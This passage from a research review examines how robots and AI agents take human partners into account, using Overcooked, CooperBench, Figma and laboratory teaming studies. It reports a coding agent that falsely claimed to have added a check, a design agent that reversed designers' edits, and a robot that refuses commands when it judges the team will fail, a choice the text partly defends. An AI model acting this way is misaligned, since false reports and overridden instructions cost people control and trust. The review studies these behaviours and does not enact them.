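An agent that always gives way may never finish its own task. Schwarting and colleagues point out that a car trying to turn left in heavy traffic may wait indefinitely, because the intersection might never clear. The lift robot has the same problem on a busy morning. Suppose that every three minutes there is a 0.9 probability that somebody needs the lift and would lose eight minutes without it. If the robot yields each time, its delivery will be 27 minutes late on average, and if somebody always needs the lift, the delivery will never arrive.

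It is a mistake to treat every minute of delay to the delivery as equally harmful, because the medicines are for patients, and the longer they wait, the more harm another minute may do. Each of the robot's decisions to yield still seems right, since three minutes is less than eight, and so does the total, since nine yields save the staff 72 minutes. At w = 1, the robot should stop yielding once three more minutes of delay do more harm than eight lost minutes for the person at the lift, which happens when a minute's delay to the medicines counts for more than about 2.7 minutes of that person's time. If a robot seems too considerate, the reason may just be that its objective leaves out the people waiting for its delivery.

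Robots also get stuck when they treat people as obstacles that never make room. In *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause showed that a robot in a dense crowd can rate every path unsafe and stop moving. Their solution was to have the robot account for people adjusting their paths to avoid it. But a robot that can predict when people will step aside can also use those predictions to push through, which is how Sun and colleagues explain cars that cut in. Their courtesy term addresses this by penalizing the car when it forces someone to brake. The car can still merge into dense traffic if the time it saves outweighs the inconvenience to the driver behind.

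## Whether trained agents learn to take partners into account

A designer could also reward the agent for the whole team's performance, without giving the partner a separate place in the agent's objective. Suppose a hospital trains its lift robot by trial and error in a simulation, and the robot's score falls by one for every minute that any delivery or patient is late. Taking the lift from a nurse with a bed lowers the score by eight, while waiting lowers it by three. With enough practice, the robot should learn to wait for her, although nobody wrote a rule about nurses or set a partner weight.

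A robot trained with a simulated nurse may not learn to take her needs into account if it can score well without her, for example by making most of its deliveries at night. It may also learn habits that suit only its training partner. If the simulated nurse always stood to the left of the doors when she needed the lift, the robot could learn to rely on that signal, which a real nurse wouldn't know to give. A team reward also counts a partner's needs only as far as they affect the score, so it doesn't include a nurse's dislike of sharing a lift with a robot.

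### Learning to cook with a copy of oneself

Researchers have mostly studied this question in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it, and both receive the same 20 points.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built this version for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* to examine self-play, in which an agent trains with copies of itself. Self-play had produced agents that could compete with human experts at games such as Go. An opponent's unexpected mistake only helps the agent in a competitive game, but a partner's mistake in a cooperative game hurts both players. In one of the paper's illustrations, an agent makes a move that would earn 8 if its partner also played perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and they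 earn 1, the worst possible result.

Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained by self-play, or within a population of other agents, with an agent trained alongside a model of human play. They built the model from recordings of about 16 games per kitchen, played by pairs of people. Each of 60 people recruited online then played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two.

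The researchers also describe what seemed to go wrong. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agents used only the top one. While a person filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for them to deliver a soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these agents usually moved as if everyone would go round in the same direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model tended to adapt to a person's route when it was carrying onions. When it was carrying a plate to collect soup, it kept to the shorter path even if someone was in the way.

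The agent may have learned only which route earned points soonest, even though that difference looks like a sensible judgement about when to yield. The scores also reflect the players' consideration for the agents. Players learned where an agent would not give way and kept clear of it, which raised the team's score without any change in the agent.

Later researchers tried to prepare agents for a wider range of partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent on several different ways of sharing the work and tested it with 25 people. In the ring-shaped kitchen, people scored higher on average with the agent than with an expert human partner. Trained agents can still stop making progress when a partner behaves in unfamiliar ways. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that when people left plates on several counters, the agents from the 2019 study stood in corners or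 kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) shows that a team reward can leave out what a partner wants. Its kitchens have both onions and tomatoes, but tomato soup takes many extra moves, so agents trained for points learn to cook only onions. When a human partner wanted to make tomato soup, one such agent spoiled the plan, and the reward it was trained on gave it no reason to do otherwise.

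Carroll and colleagues had suggested training a single agent in many kitchens, so that it couldn't rely on habits that work in only one. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the kitchen and the partner during training. The resulting agent could still play in 100 unfamiliar kitchens, where agents trained in a single kitchen failed. In a study with 73 people, it also coordinated better than agents trained with the earlier methods. But a team's score can't show whether the two players helped each other or one of them did nearly everything.

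### Counting the onions that change hands

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, measure the help separately from the score. They describe each action by its preconditions, which must be true before someone can take it, and its effects, which become true afterwards. An interdependence is a pair of actions by different players in which the first makes the second possible:

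add(a_j at time t₀) ⊆ pre(a_i at time t₀ + k)

Here add(a_j) is what player j's action makes true, and pre(a_i) is what player i's action requires k steps later. Player j is the giver and player i is the receiver.

Suppose one cook puts an onion on the counter at step 10, and the other picks it up at step 14. The two actions form an interdependence because the first makes "onion on counter" true and the second requires it. The interdependence is constructive if it is also goal-reaching and non-looping. Goal-reaching means that the onion ends up in a soup the team delivers. Non-looping means that the giver doesn't get the onion back in the same state and the receiver hasn't held it in that state before.

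| What happens after the first cook puts down the onion | Goal-reaching | Non-looping | Constructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second cook puts it in a pot, and the team serves the soup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The second cook moves it to another counter, where it stays | No | Yes | No |
| The second cook hands it back, and the first cook uses it in a soup | Yes | No | No |

The non-looping condition stops two players from gaining credit by passing an onion back and forth, but it can also exclude useful help. In a rescue example from Biswas and colleagues, a nurse hands a medical kit to a teammate to free her hands, then takes it back to treat a victim. To count this as help, the designer has to record the reason for the transfer in the kit's state.

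The researchers tested four agents, FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE. Each had trained with a varied population of artificial partners, mainly for the task reward. The agents played in two kitchens, one where the players have to pass things to each other and one where either player can make soup alone.

In the second kitchen, the researchers first paired each agent with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter for it. COLE's team averaged 0.6 constructive interdependencies, but would have averaged about 4.4 if COLE had played its part fully. COLE left 89 per cent of the scripted cook's offers unused. HSP and FCP used none and scored no points.

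The agents also played with 36 students, five of them in a pilot study. The table shows the averages for each kind of team.

| Agent | Score, help optional | Constructive interdependencies | Person's offers left unused | Score, help required | Constructive interdependencies | Person's offers left unused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
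| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

The correlation between score and constructive interdependence was 0.81 where help was required but only 0.19 where it was optional, so in the optional case a good score was weak evidence that the players had helped each other. Biswas and colleagues attribute this to training, in which an agent that already earns points by working alone rarely explores cooperative strategies and so continues to work alone.

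The higher correlation probably reflects the kitchen more than the agents. At 20 points a soup, all four averages come to almost exactly four constructive interdependencies per soup, as expected if three onions and a dish have to cross the counter each time. In the optional kitchen, COLE's teams had about one for every two soups.

The students didn't seem to notice how many of their offers went unused. In the optional kitchen, they rated their agreement that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together at an average of 3.33 out of 5, slightly but significantly above neutral.

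The measure counts every onion a person puts on the counter as a possible start to cooperation, even if they only wanted to free their hands, so some of the unused offers may not have been offers. It also misses restraint, such as stepping aside to let a partner pass, because nothing is handed over. Comparing the kitchen where help is required with the one where it is optional doesn't fix this. When help is required, the agent also needs its partner's onions to score, so it has a selfish reason to take them. A fairer comparison would use the optional kitchen twice and block the person's route to the pots in one of the runs. In that run, the agent could still cook alone, but the person would depend on the agent to get their onions into a pot.

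Biswas and colleagues also tried adding constructive interdependence to the training reward:

r = r_task + 0.3 × r_teaming

With the new reward, three of the methods produced more constructive interdependencies and performed the task about as well. These results are preliminary and come from training curves, not tests with people. The new reward is given for hand-overs whether or not they help, so an agent could earn it by passing its partner an onion that the partner could have fetched more quickly.

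### Coding agents that read the message and carry on

Agents built on large language models can exchange plans in ordinary sentences, so they don't have to guess what a partner is doing from its movements. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses 652 programming tasks to test whether this is enough for agents to coordinate. In each task, two agents start from the same program and add different features to it. The features are compatible, but in 77.3 per cent of the tasks the reference solutions conflict because they change overlapping code. Each agent works in its own copy and sees only its own assignment, but the two can message each other at any time. When they finish, the researchers merge the changes and test both features.

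Pairs of agents using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent given both features. The single agent had an advantage because it could read both assignments and see all the code. In a smaller test of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 per cent with two agents to 30 per cent with four.

The agents used up to a fifth of their steps to communicate. Their messages reduced conflicts when the researchers merged the code. Agents that sent a plan in their first turn had conflicts in 29.4 per cent of cases, compared with 51.5 per cent for the rest. But the agents succeeded no more often than when they couldn't communicate. In one failed task, they had agreed on who would edit which lines but never discussed what values their code should use.

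Khatua and colleagues read 50 failures to find the causes. They attribute 26 per cent to poor communication, such as a direct question that got no answer, and 32 per cent to broken commitments. In one case, an agent promised to add a check at certain lines and later reported that it had done so, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner had relied on the report because it couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code.

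In the largest group of cases, 42 per cent, an agent had been told what its partner was doing and still acted as if that work didn't exist. In one case, an agent said it would call a function its partner was writing, and the partner explained where it would put the related code. The first agent then wrote its own part as though that code would never be there.

The researchers suspect that training is part of the cause. Models learn to be wary of claims they can't check, because users sometimes try to mislead them, but an agent that can't see its partner's code has to trust what the partner says about it. The researchers didn't test this explanation. The models date from 2025, so the success rates may not hold for newer ones.

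An agent may also infer that its partner has changed plans and still finish what it was doing. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, call this the belief-action gap. They measure it as the share of decisions in which an agent has correctly identified its partner's current task but chooses or continues a task that doesn't complement it. For example, it may infer that its partner is fetching a dish and still fetch one too. In the BOID architecture, a robot whose intentions override its obligations behaves similarly once it has decided to ride.

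Their remedy is a separate program that estimates the partner's task from its movements:

P(task | actions) ∝ P(task) × Π P(action | task)

Suppose the partner is equally likely to be fetching an onion or a dish, and then takes two steps towards the dishes. If each step has a probability of 0.8 when it wants a dish and 0.2 when it wants an onion, the products are 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32 for the dish and 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02 for the onion. The probability that it is fetching a dish is therefore 0.32/0.34, or about 0.94. If the partner then contradicts this estimate by heading for the onions, and the estimate had been stable and confident, the program interrupts the agent and has the language model make a new plan.

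This reduced the gap in two *Overcooked* kitchens. Agents with simpler rules for when to replan could earn a similar reward, but only by replanning more than 100 times per game, roughly a hundred times as often. The agents already had some estimate of their partner, so the improvement came from letting a change in that estimate interrupt the plan.

### An agent that undid designers' work

Human partners also change their minds about the work while they watch it develop. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied professional designers who shared a canvas in Figma, a web design program, with an agent that drew on it step by step.

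Ten designers used the first version. Seeing the agent's progress made most of them want to join in, for example by correcting an element to show what they meant. But the agent recorded only that the canvas had changed, not who had changed it. It sometimes misread or reversed their edits, and the designers who experienced this stopped intervening while it worked. Several were already reluctant to intervene because their experience with other agents made them fear that any change would derail it.

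Son and colleagues then built a second agent, CLEO, which keeps separate records of its own actions and the designer's. It gives the designer's changes priority and updates its plan only when those changes conflict with it or suggest a new direction. If the designer finishes a section CLEO had planned for later, CLEO should drop it from the plan. If the designer copies a half-finished page to try another idea, CLEO should leave the copy alone and continue with the original.

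Twelve other designers used CLEO, and the researchers interviewed them the next day or later, using recordings of their sessions. The sessions contained 255 turns, each consisting of one request and the agent's response. In 33.73 per cent of turns, the designer worked directly on the agent's task or output while the agent was still running. Designers stopped the agent in only 7.06 per cent. Some discovered what they wanted by watching the unfinished work, so designers would still have some reasons to intervene if the agent were more accurate.

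The designers were more willing to work alongside CLEO, but this wasn't a controlled comparison, because the two studies had different participants and CLEO also had a stop button and accepted new spoken instructions while working. The percentages measure what the designers did, not how often CLEO interpreted them correctly. Son and colleagues acknowledge that they studied few people for a short time and didn't vary the agent's speed or ability.

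### Which requirement was missing

None of these studies included the changed-dependence test, in which only the partner's need changes. Their results can still suggest which requirement an agent lacked and what an experimenter would need to do to check.

| Case | What was probably missing | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The first Figma agent reversed designers' edits | Awareness of who had made each change | Give it that record and change nothing else |
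| A self-play cook waited at the wrong pot | Awareness of what a human partner would do next | Give it a correct prediction and see whether it moves |
| Cooks left people's onions on the counter | Awareness or consideration | Block the person's route to the pots |
| A coding agent ignored its partner's stated plan | Consideration, if it still had the plan when it wrote the code | Ask it to describe the partner's code just before it writes its own |
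| An agent continued a task after correctly identifying its partner's | Consideration | Change the partner's task and see whether the agent changes its own |
| A coding agent could not check its partner's promise | Capability to exchange evidence | Let each agent inspect the other's copy |

The cooks are hard to classify because a trained neural network usually doesn't keep a readable record of what its partner needs. A tester can tell that the agent could see the onion and pick it up, but not whether the agent treated the onion as an offer. Language-model agents are easier to question, but an agent that gives the right answer when asked may not have used that information when it acted.

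The same failure can also need different fixes. Better prediction would help the cook at the wrong pot, but it would do little for an agent that already predicts its partner correctly and still doesn't change its plan. That agent needs an incentive to change, which training can provide if the reward depends on what happens to the partner afterwards.

### Rewarding the effect on the rest of a conversation

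Developers commonly train language models on ratings of single replies. A model trained this way has little reason to ask a question, because a complete answer usually looks more helpful at the time. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, instead reward a reply for how the whole conversation turns out. During training, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation from each possible reply. The reward for a reply m is the average over these continuations:

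reward(m) = average of [task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + rating of the interaction]

Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, so the middle term penalises long conversations that take up the user's time. The constant λ sets how quickly that penalty grows, much as a partner weight would. A third language model supplies the rating.

In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model immediately writes code that also removes common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asks how the user wants the text split. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the code higher. A reward for immediate success gave both replies zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher than the code only when the scoring included simulated later turns of the conversation. Wu and colleagues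 found that simulating two further turns was a good compromise between accuracy and the amount of computation.

The researchers also gave the trained model questions from a dataset it hadn't trained on, some ambiguous and some clear. This comes close to the changed-dependence test, since a user with an ambiguous question depends on the model to notice the ambiguity.

| Model | Asked for clarification when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
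|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before this training | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after this training | 52.8% | 27.7% |

After training, the gap between the two columns grew from about 7 percentage points to 25, so the user's need had more influence on the model's choice. But the model also asked nearly three times as many unnecessary questions. The questions given to the model may also have differed in ways other than ambiguity, which a strict test would rule out.

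In a study with 201 people who wrote documents with an AI assistant, the trained model increased satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and reduced the time spent by 10.4 per cent compared with the original. Instructing the original model to ask questions made people slower, because many of its questions were unnecessary. The trained model also asked some unnecessary questions, and one participant complained that it asked for information they had already given. The model was small by current standards, and the tasks were short.

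The result also depends on the simulated user. A model trained with an endlessly patient simulated user may learn to ask too much, just as the self-play cooks learned to expect partners like themselves. *CollabBench* (2026) trains language-model agents with simulated teammates that have different profiles. *LLawCo* (2026) has agents summarise their past failures as rules of cooperation, then trains them to follow those rules.

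Researchers haven't settled whether an agent's training partner should also be learning. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) cites a finding that an agent trained against a fixed partner learns to act independently, and that cooperation emerges only when all the agents train together. Carroll and colleagues had better results training an agent with a fixed model of human play than with self-play, in which both players learn. But their agent couldn't learn how people adapt, because the model it practised with never adapted. Agents that all train together, however, may become good partners only for each other. A hospital can't retrain its nurses every time it updates a robot, so the robot would have to practise with simulated nurses who only sometimes change their habits.

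## What experiments with people show

A simulated partner can't lose track of what a robot is doing or get tired of its questions. To measure effects like these, researchers have to study people working with machines, and most have used computer games or short laboratory tasks. They record what people and machines do, such as how many errors they make, and ask people for their impressions. The recorded behavior and people's impressions often conflict.

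### More autonomy in Blocks World for Teams

The twelve people in the all-human pilot study played Blocks World for Teams, a game in which players fetch coloured blocks from different rooms in a set order. Johnson and colleagues noticed that the players' messages changed with the complexity of the order. When it was simple, players mostly talked about where blocks were and who would do what. When it was complicated, progress updates were the most common messages, and players often announced that they had picked up a block or asked whether somebody else had.

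The teams had two, three, four, five, six and eight members. That makes 28 places for twelve people, so some must have played in several teams. Part of the change may therefore reflect their growing experience with the game.

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) paired people with a software agent that told them when it had finished a task and nothing else. The agent never made a mistake and remembered everything it had seen. Twenty-four students at Delft each played once at each of four levels of autonomy.

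| Level | What the person told the agent to do | What the agent decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each single step, such as going to a room | Nothing |
| 2 | Several steps at once, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | Find a colour or deliver it | Which room to search |
| 4 | Achieve the goal | Everything |

As the agent's autonomy rose, the students gave it fewer commands and ranked it as less demanding to work with. They also ranked themselves as less aware of what it was doing and what it would do next. Both trends were statistically significant.

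At level 4, the agent and the student sometimes carried blocks of the same colour when the team needed only one. This was partly a result of the design, since only the level 4 agent chose its own blocks. The agent also blocked the student's way into a room far more often than at any other level. Players lost ten blocks in the whole experiment, five at level 4 and three at level 1, by dropping them in the wrong place or delivering them out of order. Ten is too few for much of a comparison between levels.

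The effect on speed is uncertain. Average completion times seemed to improve with autonomy and then get worse, as the researchers had predicted, but the differences were not significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a wasted trip took only about 30 seconds. Johnson and his co-authors point out that level 4 was not the fastest for 20 of the 24 students (83 per cent), but if the level made no difference, the same would be true of any of the four levels for 18 students (75 per cent).

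The students' opinions were clearer. Fifteen thought their team had performed best at level 3, and four chose level 4. They also preferred to play again with the level 3 agent. Their reasons included its predictability and the fact that it was "automatic, but still have control".

The agent did not take account of what its partner was carrying or where its partner was going at any level of autonomy. The experiment shows some effects of raising autonomy without consideration, but it doesn't show that adding consideration would remove them. Testing that would have required a second level 4 agent that avoided any colour the student had already picked up.

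It is also hard to tell from completion time why a team was fast or slow. In *RT4T*, a description of the game's successor, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of two robots that both finish a course in five minutes. One may have half the top speed of the other, which lost its advantage by taking bad routes. The level 4 agent could likewise have saved time by never waiting for a command and lost it by fetching blocks nobody needed. It spent much less time idle than the level 1 agent, but their teams visited about the same number of rooms and delivered about the same number of blocks. A hospital that judged its robots by how little time they spent idle could similarly overrate robots that were busy with unneeded work.

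### A robot that refuses an order

If a robot detects that its team is about to fail, it may have to disregard its partner's instructions. Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, tested whether people would accept this. Ten students imagined they were exploring a planet. They solved multiplication problems, which stood for measuring rocks, while a robot looked for a place to transmit the results to a spacecraft. They had four minutes, and if they transmitted nothing, the run failed. The robot was simulated, but the students believed it was real and in another room.

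Each student did three runs with a robot that waited for orders and three with one that could act by itself. The second robot gave each of its goals a priority by multiplying the goal's importance, which is its benefit minus its cost, by its urgency. For obeying commands, the priority stayed at

(1800 − 600) × 0.5 = 600.

For transmitting the data, it rose with the number of seconds, t, since the start:

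(1800 − 200) × 0.46 × t/240.

This value passes 600 after about 196 seconds, and from then on the robot prioritized transmitting over obeying commands. It also started looking for a good location after 150 seconds if it wasn't already at one. The robot announced these changes and gave a reason whenever it refused a command.

| Average per student | Robot acted on its own | Robot waited for orders |
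|---|---|---|
| Successful transmissions out of three | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Commands given | 54.4 | 79.9 |
| Problems completed | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Problems solved correctly | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| "Helpful" (1 to 9) | 7.3 | 3.4 |
| "Like a member of the team" (1 to 9) | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| "Appeared to disobey my commands" (1 to 9) | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The differences in transmissions and commands were highly significant. The students may also have been more accurate, perhaps because they had less to keep track of, but that difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.08). Nine of the ten students gave the autonomous robot at least one command that it refused, yet on average they rated it no more disobedient than the other robot.

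Each refusal served a goal the students already had, came with an explanation, and usually came with a success, so we can't tell from the study which of these reasons led students to accept it. A nurse might react differently to a robot that refused her errand to help another ward. The robot based its timing on the clock and on whether the team had transmitted its data, so it interrupted students at the same moment whether they were one digit away from an answer or sitting idle. Schermerhorn and Scheutz planned a further study with a robot whose independent actions would harm the team, which would test how much people will tolerate.

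### Lending staff between two hospitals

A better test of consideration would compare agents that differ only in how readily they help. *Human-Agent Cooperation to Support Resilience* (Chiou, 2016) came close to this with a computer game in which a person scheduled patients at one hospital and an agent scheduled them at another. Each hospital had six rooms but only three nurses, two doctors and two surgeons. Every patient needed a nurse, so neither hospital could fill all its rooms without borrowing nurses.

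Chiou built a high-cooperation and a low-cooperation agent. Both were more willing to lend staff when few patients were waiting in their own hospital.

| Patients waiting at the agent's hospital | High-cooperation agent lent | Low-cooperation agent lent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% of the time | 50% of the time |
| 3 or 4 | 75% of the time | 25% of the time |
| 5 or 6 | 50% of the time | Never |

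The two agents also differed in how they asked for staff. The high-cooperation agent first checked whether the person had the doctor or nurse it wanted, while the low-cooperation agent asked whenever it was short of staff, even if the person had nobody to send.

In each of two experiments, 36 people played two eight-minute rounds with each agent. One hospital was busy while the other was quiet, so that lending could benefit both. In both experiments, the two hospitals together treated more patients when people played with the more cooperative agent, although the difference was small in the first.

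People were more willing to help the more cooperative agent. In the first experiment, they accepted 36 per cent of the high-cooperation agent's requests for staff they had, compared with 23 per cent of the other agent's. They didn't exploit the high-cooperation agent by asking it for more staff and keeping what they got, but they sent it about 19 per cent fewer staff than it sent them.

In the second experiment, the person's busy period came first. Many people were too busy assigning their own patients to ask for much help until that period was ending. By then they had a queue, the agent was getting busy too, and the staff it needed were still in the person's hospital. The agent's willingness to help was therefore of little use to them.

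Chiou's follow-up with 50 other people let each side give staff without waiting for a request. More staff moved between the hospitals than under the earlier rules, and the joint scores were higher. People also gave staff to the high-cooperation agent at more useful times than to the low-cooperation one. Different people tested the two sets of rules in separate experiments, so other differences between the groups could have contributed to the increases in staff sharing and joint scores.

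Chiou's trial comes closest of these to changing consideration alone, because the two agents had the same staff, abilities and goal. But the person's need affected the agent's lending only through their requests. How often the agent agreed depended on its own queue, so the high-cooperation agent may have helped simply by lending more. To rule this out, an experimenter could build two agents that lend equally often, one when the person's queue is long and the other at random moments. If the first agent and its partner treated more patients, the reason would be that the help matched the need.

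### Who assigns the work

A robot can also take decisions away from people to make the team more efficient. In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues expected people to want some say in their own work even if this slowed the team down. In a laboratory version of a factory, 24 people each assembled a Lego model with a robot that fetched parts and an assistant who could fetch and build. Each person worked under three arrangements, in varying order.

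| Who assigned the tasks | Planning time | Fetching and building time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 315 seconds | 582 seconds | 897 seconds |
| The person chose their own, the robot assigned the rest | 108 seconds | 564 seconds | 672 seconds |
| The robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds | 550 seconds |

The team was fastest when the robot decided everything, and to the researchers' surprise, people also liked this arrangement best. Planning accounted for 285 of the 347 seconds saved between the slowest arrangement and the fastest. People may therefore have valued being spared the tedious planning, which one of them called a headache, as much as being on an efficient team. Their satisfaction was not significantly related to how long they stood idle.

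Some participants still wanted control. One wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers", and another preferred to choose because some tasks were more fun. Others suggested letting the robot assign the work but allowing people to overrule it if they became bored or overwhelmed.

Gombolay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a human co-leader in place of the robot. The same software made the schedules, but participants thought the human had made them. They felt more liked and appreciated by the human than other participants had by the robot. When they could choose their own tasks, people working with the robot took on about 12 per cent more work than the software would have assigned them, while those working with the human took on about 11 per cent less. The researchers suggest that the extra work could be a novelty effect.

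When scheduling, the robot considered how fast each person had worked in training and tried not to give anyone too much to do. It had no information, under any of the arrangements, about which tasks they enjoyed. The experiment varied who had authority but not what the robot took into account. All the participants came from around a university campus and did three rounds of about fifteen minutes each, so it is hard to know how someone would feel after a year of taking assignments from the robot.

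### An agent that changes how much it decides

A designer can let an agent's authority vary with the situation. *An Evaluation of Situational Autonomy for Human-AI Collaboration in a Shared Workspace* (2024) compares such an agent with four others whose autonomy stayed the same. In the study's computer game, a person and an agent sort deliveries in an office. Only the person can pick up documents, and only the agent can fetch the labels for them. Either can answer the doorbell, but the person can't see it ring when facing the other way.

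The adaptive agent watches which documents the person is handling and predicts what colour of label they will need. It brings the label if it is confident and asks if it isn't. It also answers the door when the person can't.

Fifty people took part, ten with each agent, and each played three eight-minute rounds. A completed folder or a sorted book earned five points.

| Agent's autonomy | Average score | Average commands from the person |
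|---|---|---|
| None | 206.0 | 30 |
| Low | 197.4 | 31 |
| Moderate | 203.3 | 19 |
| High | 210.9 | 16 |
| Adaptive | 220.0 | 17.5 |

The researchers conclude that teams did best with the adaptive agent, but none of the differences in score was significant. Teams with the adaptive agent scored about nine points higher than teams with the high-autonomy agent, a difference worth less than two books. This is a quarter of the standard deviation, and detecting it reliably would take roughly 250 people with each agent.

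Teams accepted significantly more deliveries with the adaptive and high-autonomy agents than with the others, and people gave significantly fewer commands to the three agents with the most initiative than to the other two. People also rated the adaptive agent as the most intelligent. The adaptive agent's rules combined its confidence, the stakes, the partner's plans, their relative skill and whether the partner would have to change what they were doing, so even if it had clearly outperformed the other agents, the experiment would not have shown which of these factors mattered.

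### Help that gets in the way

Before that experiment, the same researchers ran a pilot study with 28 people and asked another eight to think aloud as they played. People liked it when the agent handed them the label they needed. When it brought the wrong colour, some became confused or frustrated. For example, it offered one person a blue label when they had two green documents in front of them.

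The agent could also irritate people when its prediction was correct. One complained that its suggestion was unnecessary because there was nothing else they could have done. Another, told to take over part of the work, said, "The agent should first finish its task." Better predictions would prevent the blue label but not the unnecessary suggestion. Similarly, a robot can be right that a patient needs to go to the scanner, but reminding the nurse wastes her attention if she is already pushing the bed there. To avoid this, the agent has to estimate whether its message would change what the person does, as Kamar and colleagues' rule for informing a partner requires.

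Interruptions were more disruptive in Chiou's hospital game, where each request from the agent covered the person's controls until they answered. The low-cooperation agent made more requests than the other agent, and a smaller share of them led to an exchange. Chiou suggests that the agent's inconsiderate interruptions helped lower the joint score. But this agent was also less generous, so nobody can tell how much of the loss came from the interruptions. Fong's volunteers grew tired of their robot's questions, but they had information the robot lacked. In Chiou's game, people often had to stop work only to say that they had no surgeon to spare.

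Helping can also take the helper away from its own work. In Chiou's first experiment, the low-cooperation agent treated more patients in its own hospital than the high-cooperation agent did, which partly made up for what the person lost. The two hospitals together still did better with the high-cooperation agent, so a manager who compared the agents only by the patients each had treated would have preferred the one with the worse combined result.

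Schermerhorn and Scheutz's ten students showed little sign of neglecting their own part of the task when they received help. They attempted slightly fewer problems when the robot acted on its own, 8.9 against 10.1, but completed just as many. However, they worked with each robot for only twelve minutes, and a habit of leaving things to a helper would probably take longer to form.

### Asking people how cooperative a partner was

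A team can score well because the person works around the machine, as players did in the *Overcooked* kitchens, but the score doesn't measure that effort. Researchers usually try to measure it with questions they write for each study, so the answers are hard to compare across studies.

*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) offers two standard questionnaires. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale measures how people see a partner's behaviour in a single task. It builds on Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson's list of the qualities of a good partner in joint activity, including showing one's state and intentions, knowing one's limits, accepting direction and paying attention to what matters most. The Teaming Perception Scale measures the sense of being a team, which usually grows over repeated tasks. It covers the team as a whole, the support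 people feel they gave and the support they feel they received.

The second scale draws on evolutionary theory, in which an act is cooperative if the actor loses something by it and somebody else benefits. By that standard, a robot that lets the nurse take the lift when it has nothing to deliver has not cooperated, because she benefits but the robot loses nothing.

Attig and colleagues tested the scales with 409 people in three studies, which involved a cooperative card game, a large language model and a decision-support system. Both scales distinguished between more and less cooperative partners. The scales also have versions for human partners, so a hospital could ask nurses the same questions about a robot and the porter it replaced.

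Researchers can use these scales to find out whether people felt informed, supported or able to influence a partner, even when the team's score stays the same. If nurses rate the robot as uncooperative even though their ward's deliveries are on time, they may be doing extra work that isn't logged.

The scales can't replace the changed-dependence test, because people can misjudge what a machine is doing. The students who cooked with Biswas and colleagues' agents seem to have done this. Attig and colleagues also think people must see a machine as pursuing goals before they can feel they are on a team with it. A pedestrian crossing would therefore probably get a low rating for teaming, although it can pass the test. A lift robot that gives way without the nurse noticing might also get a low rating.
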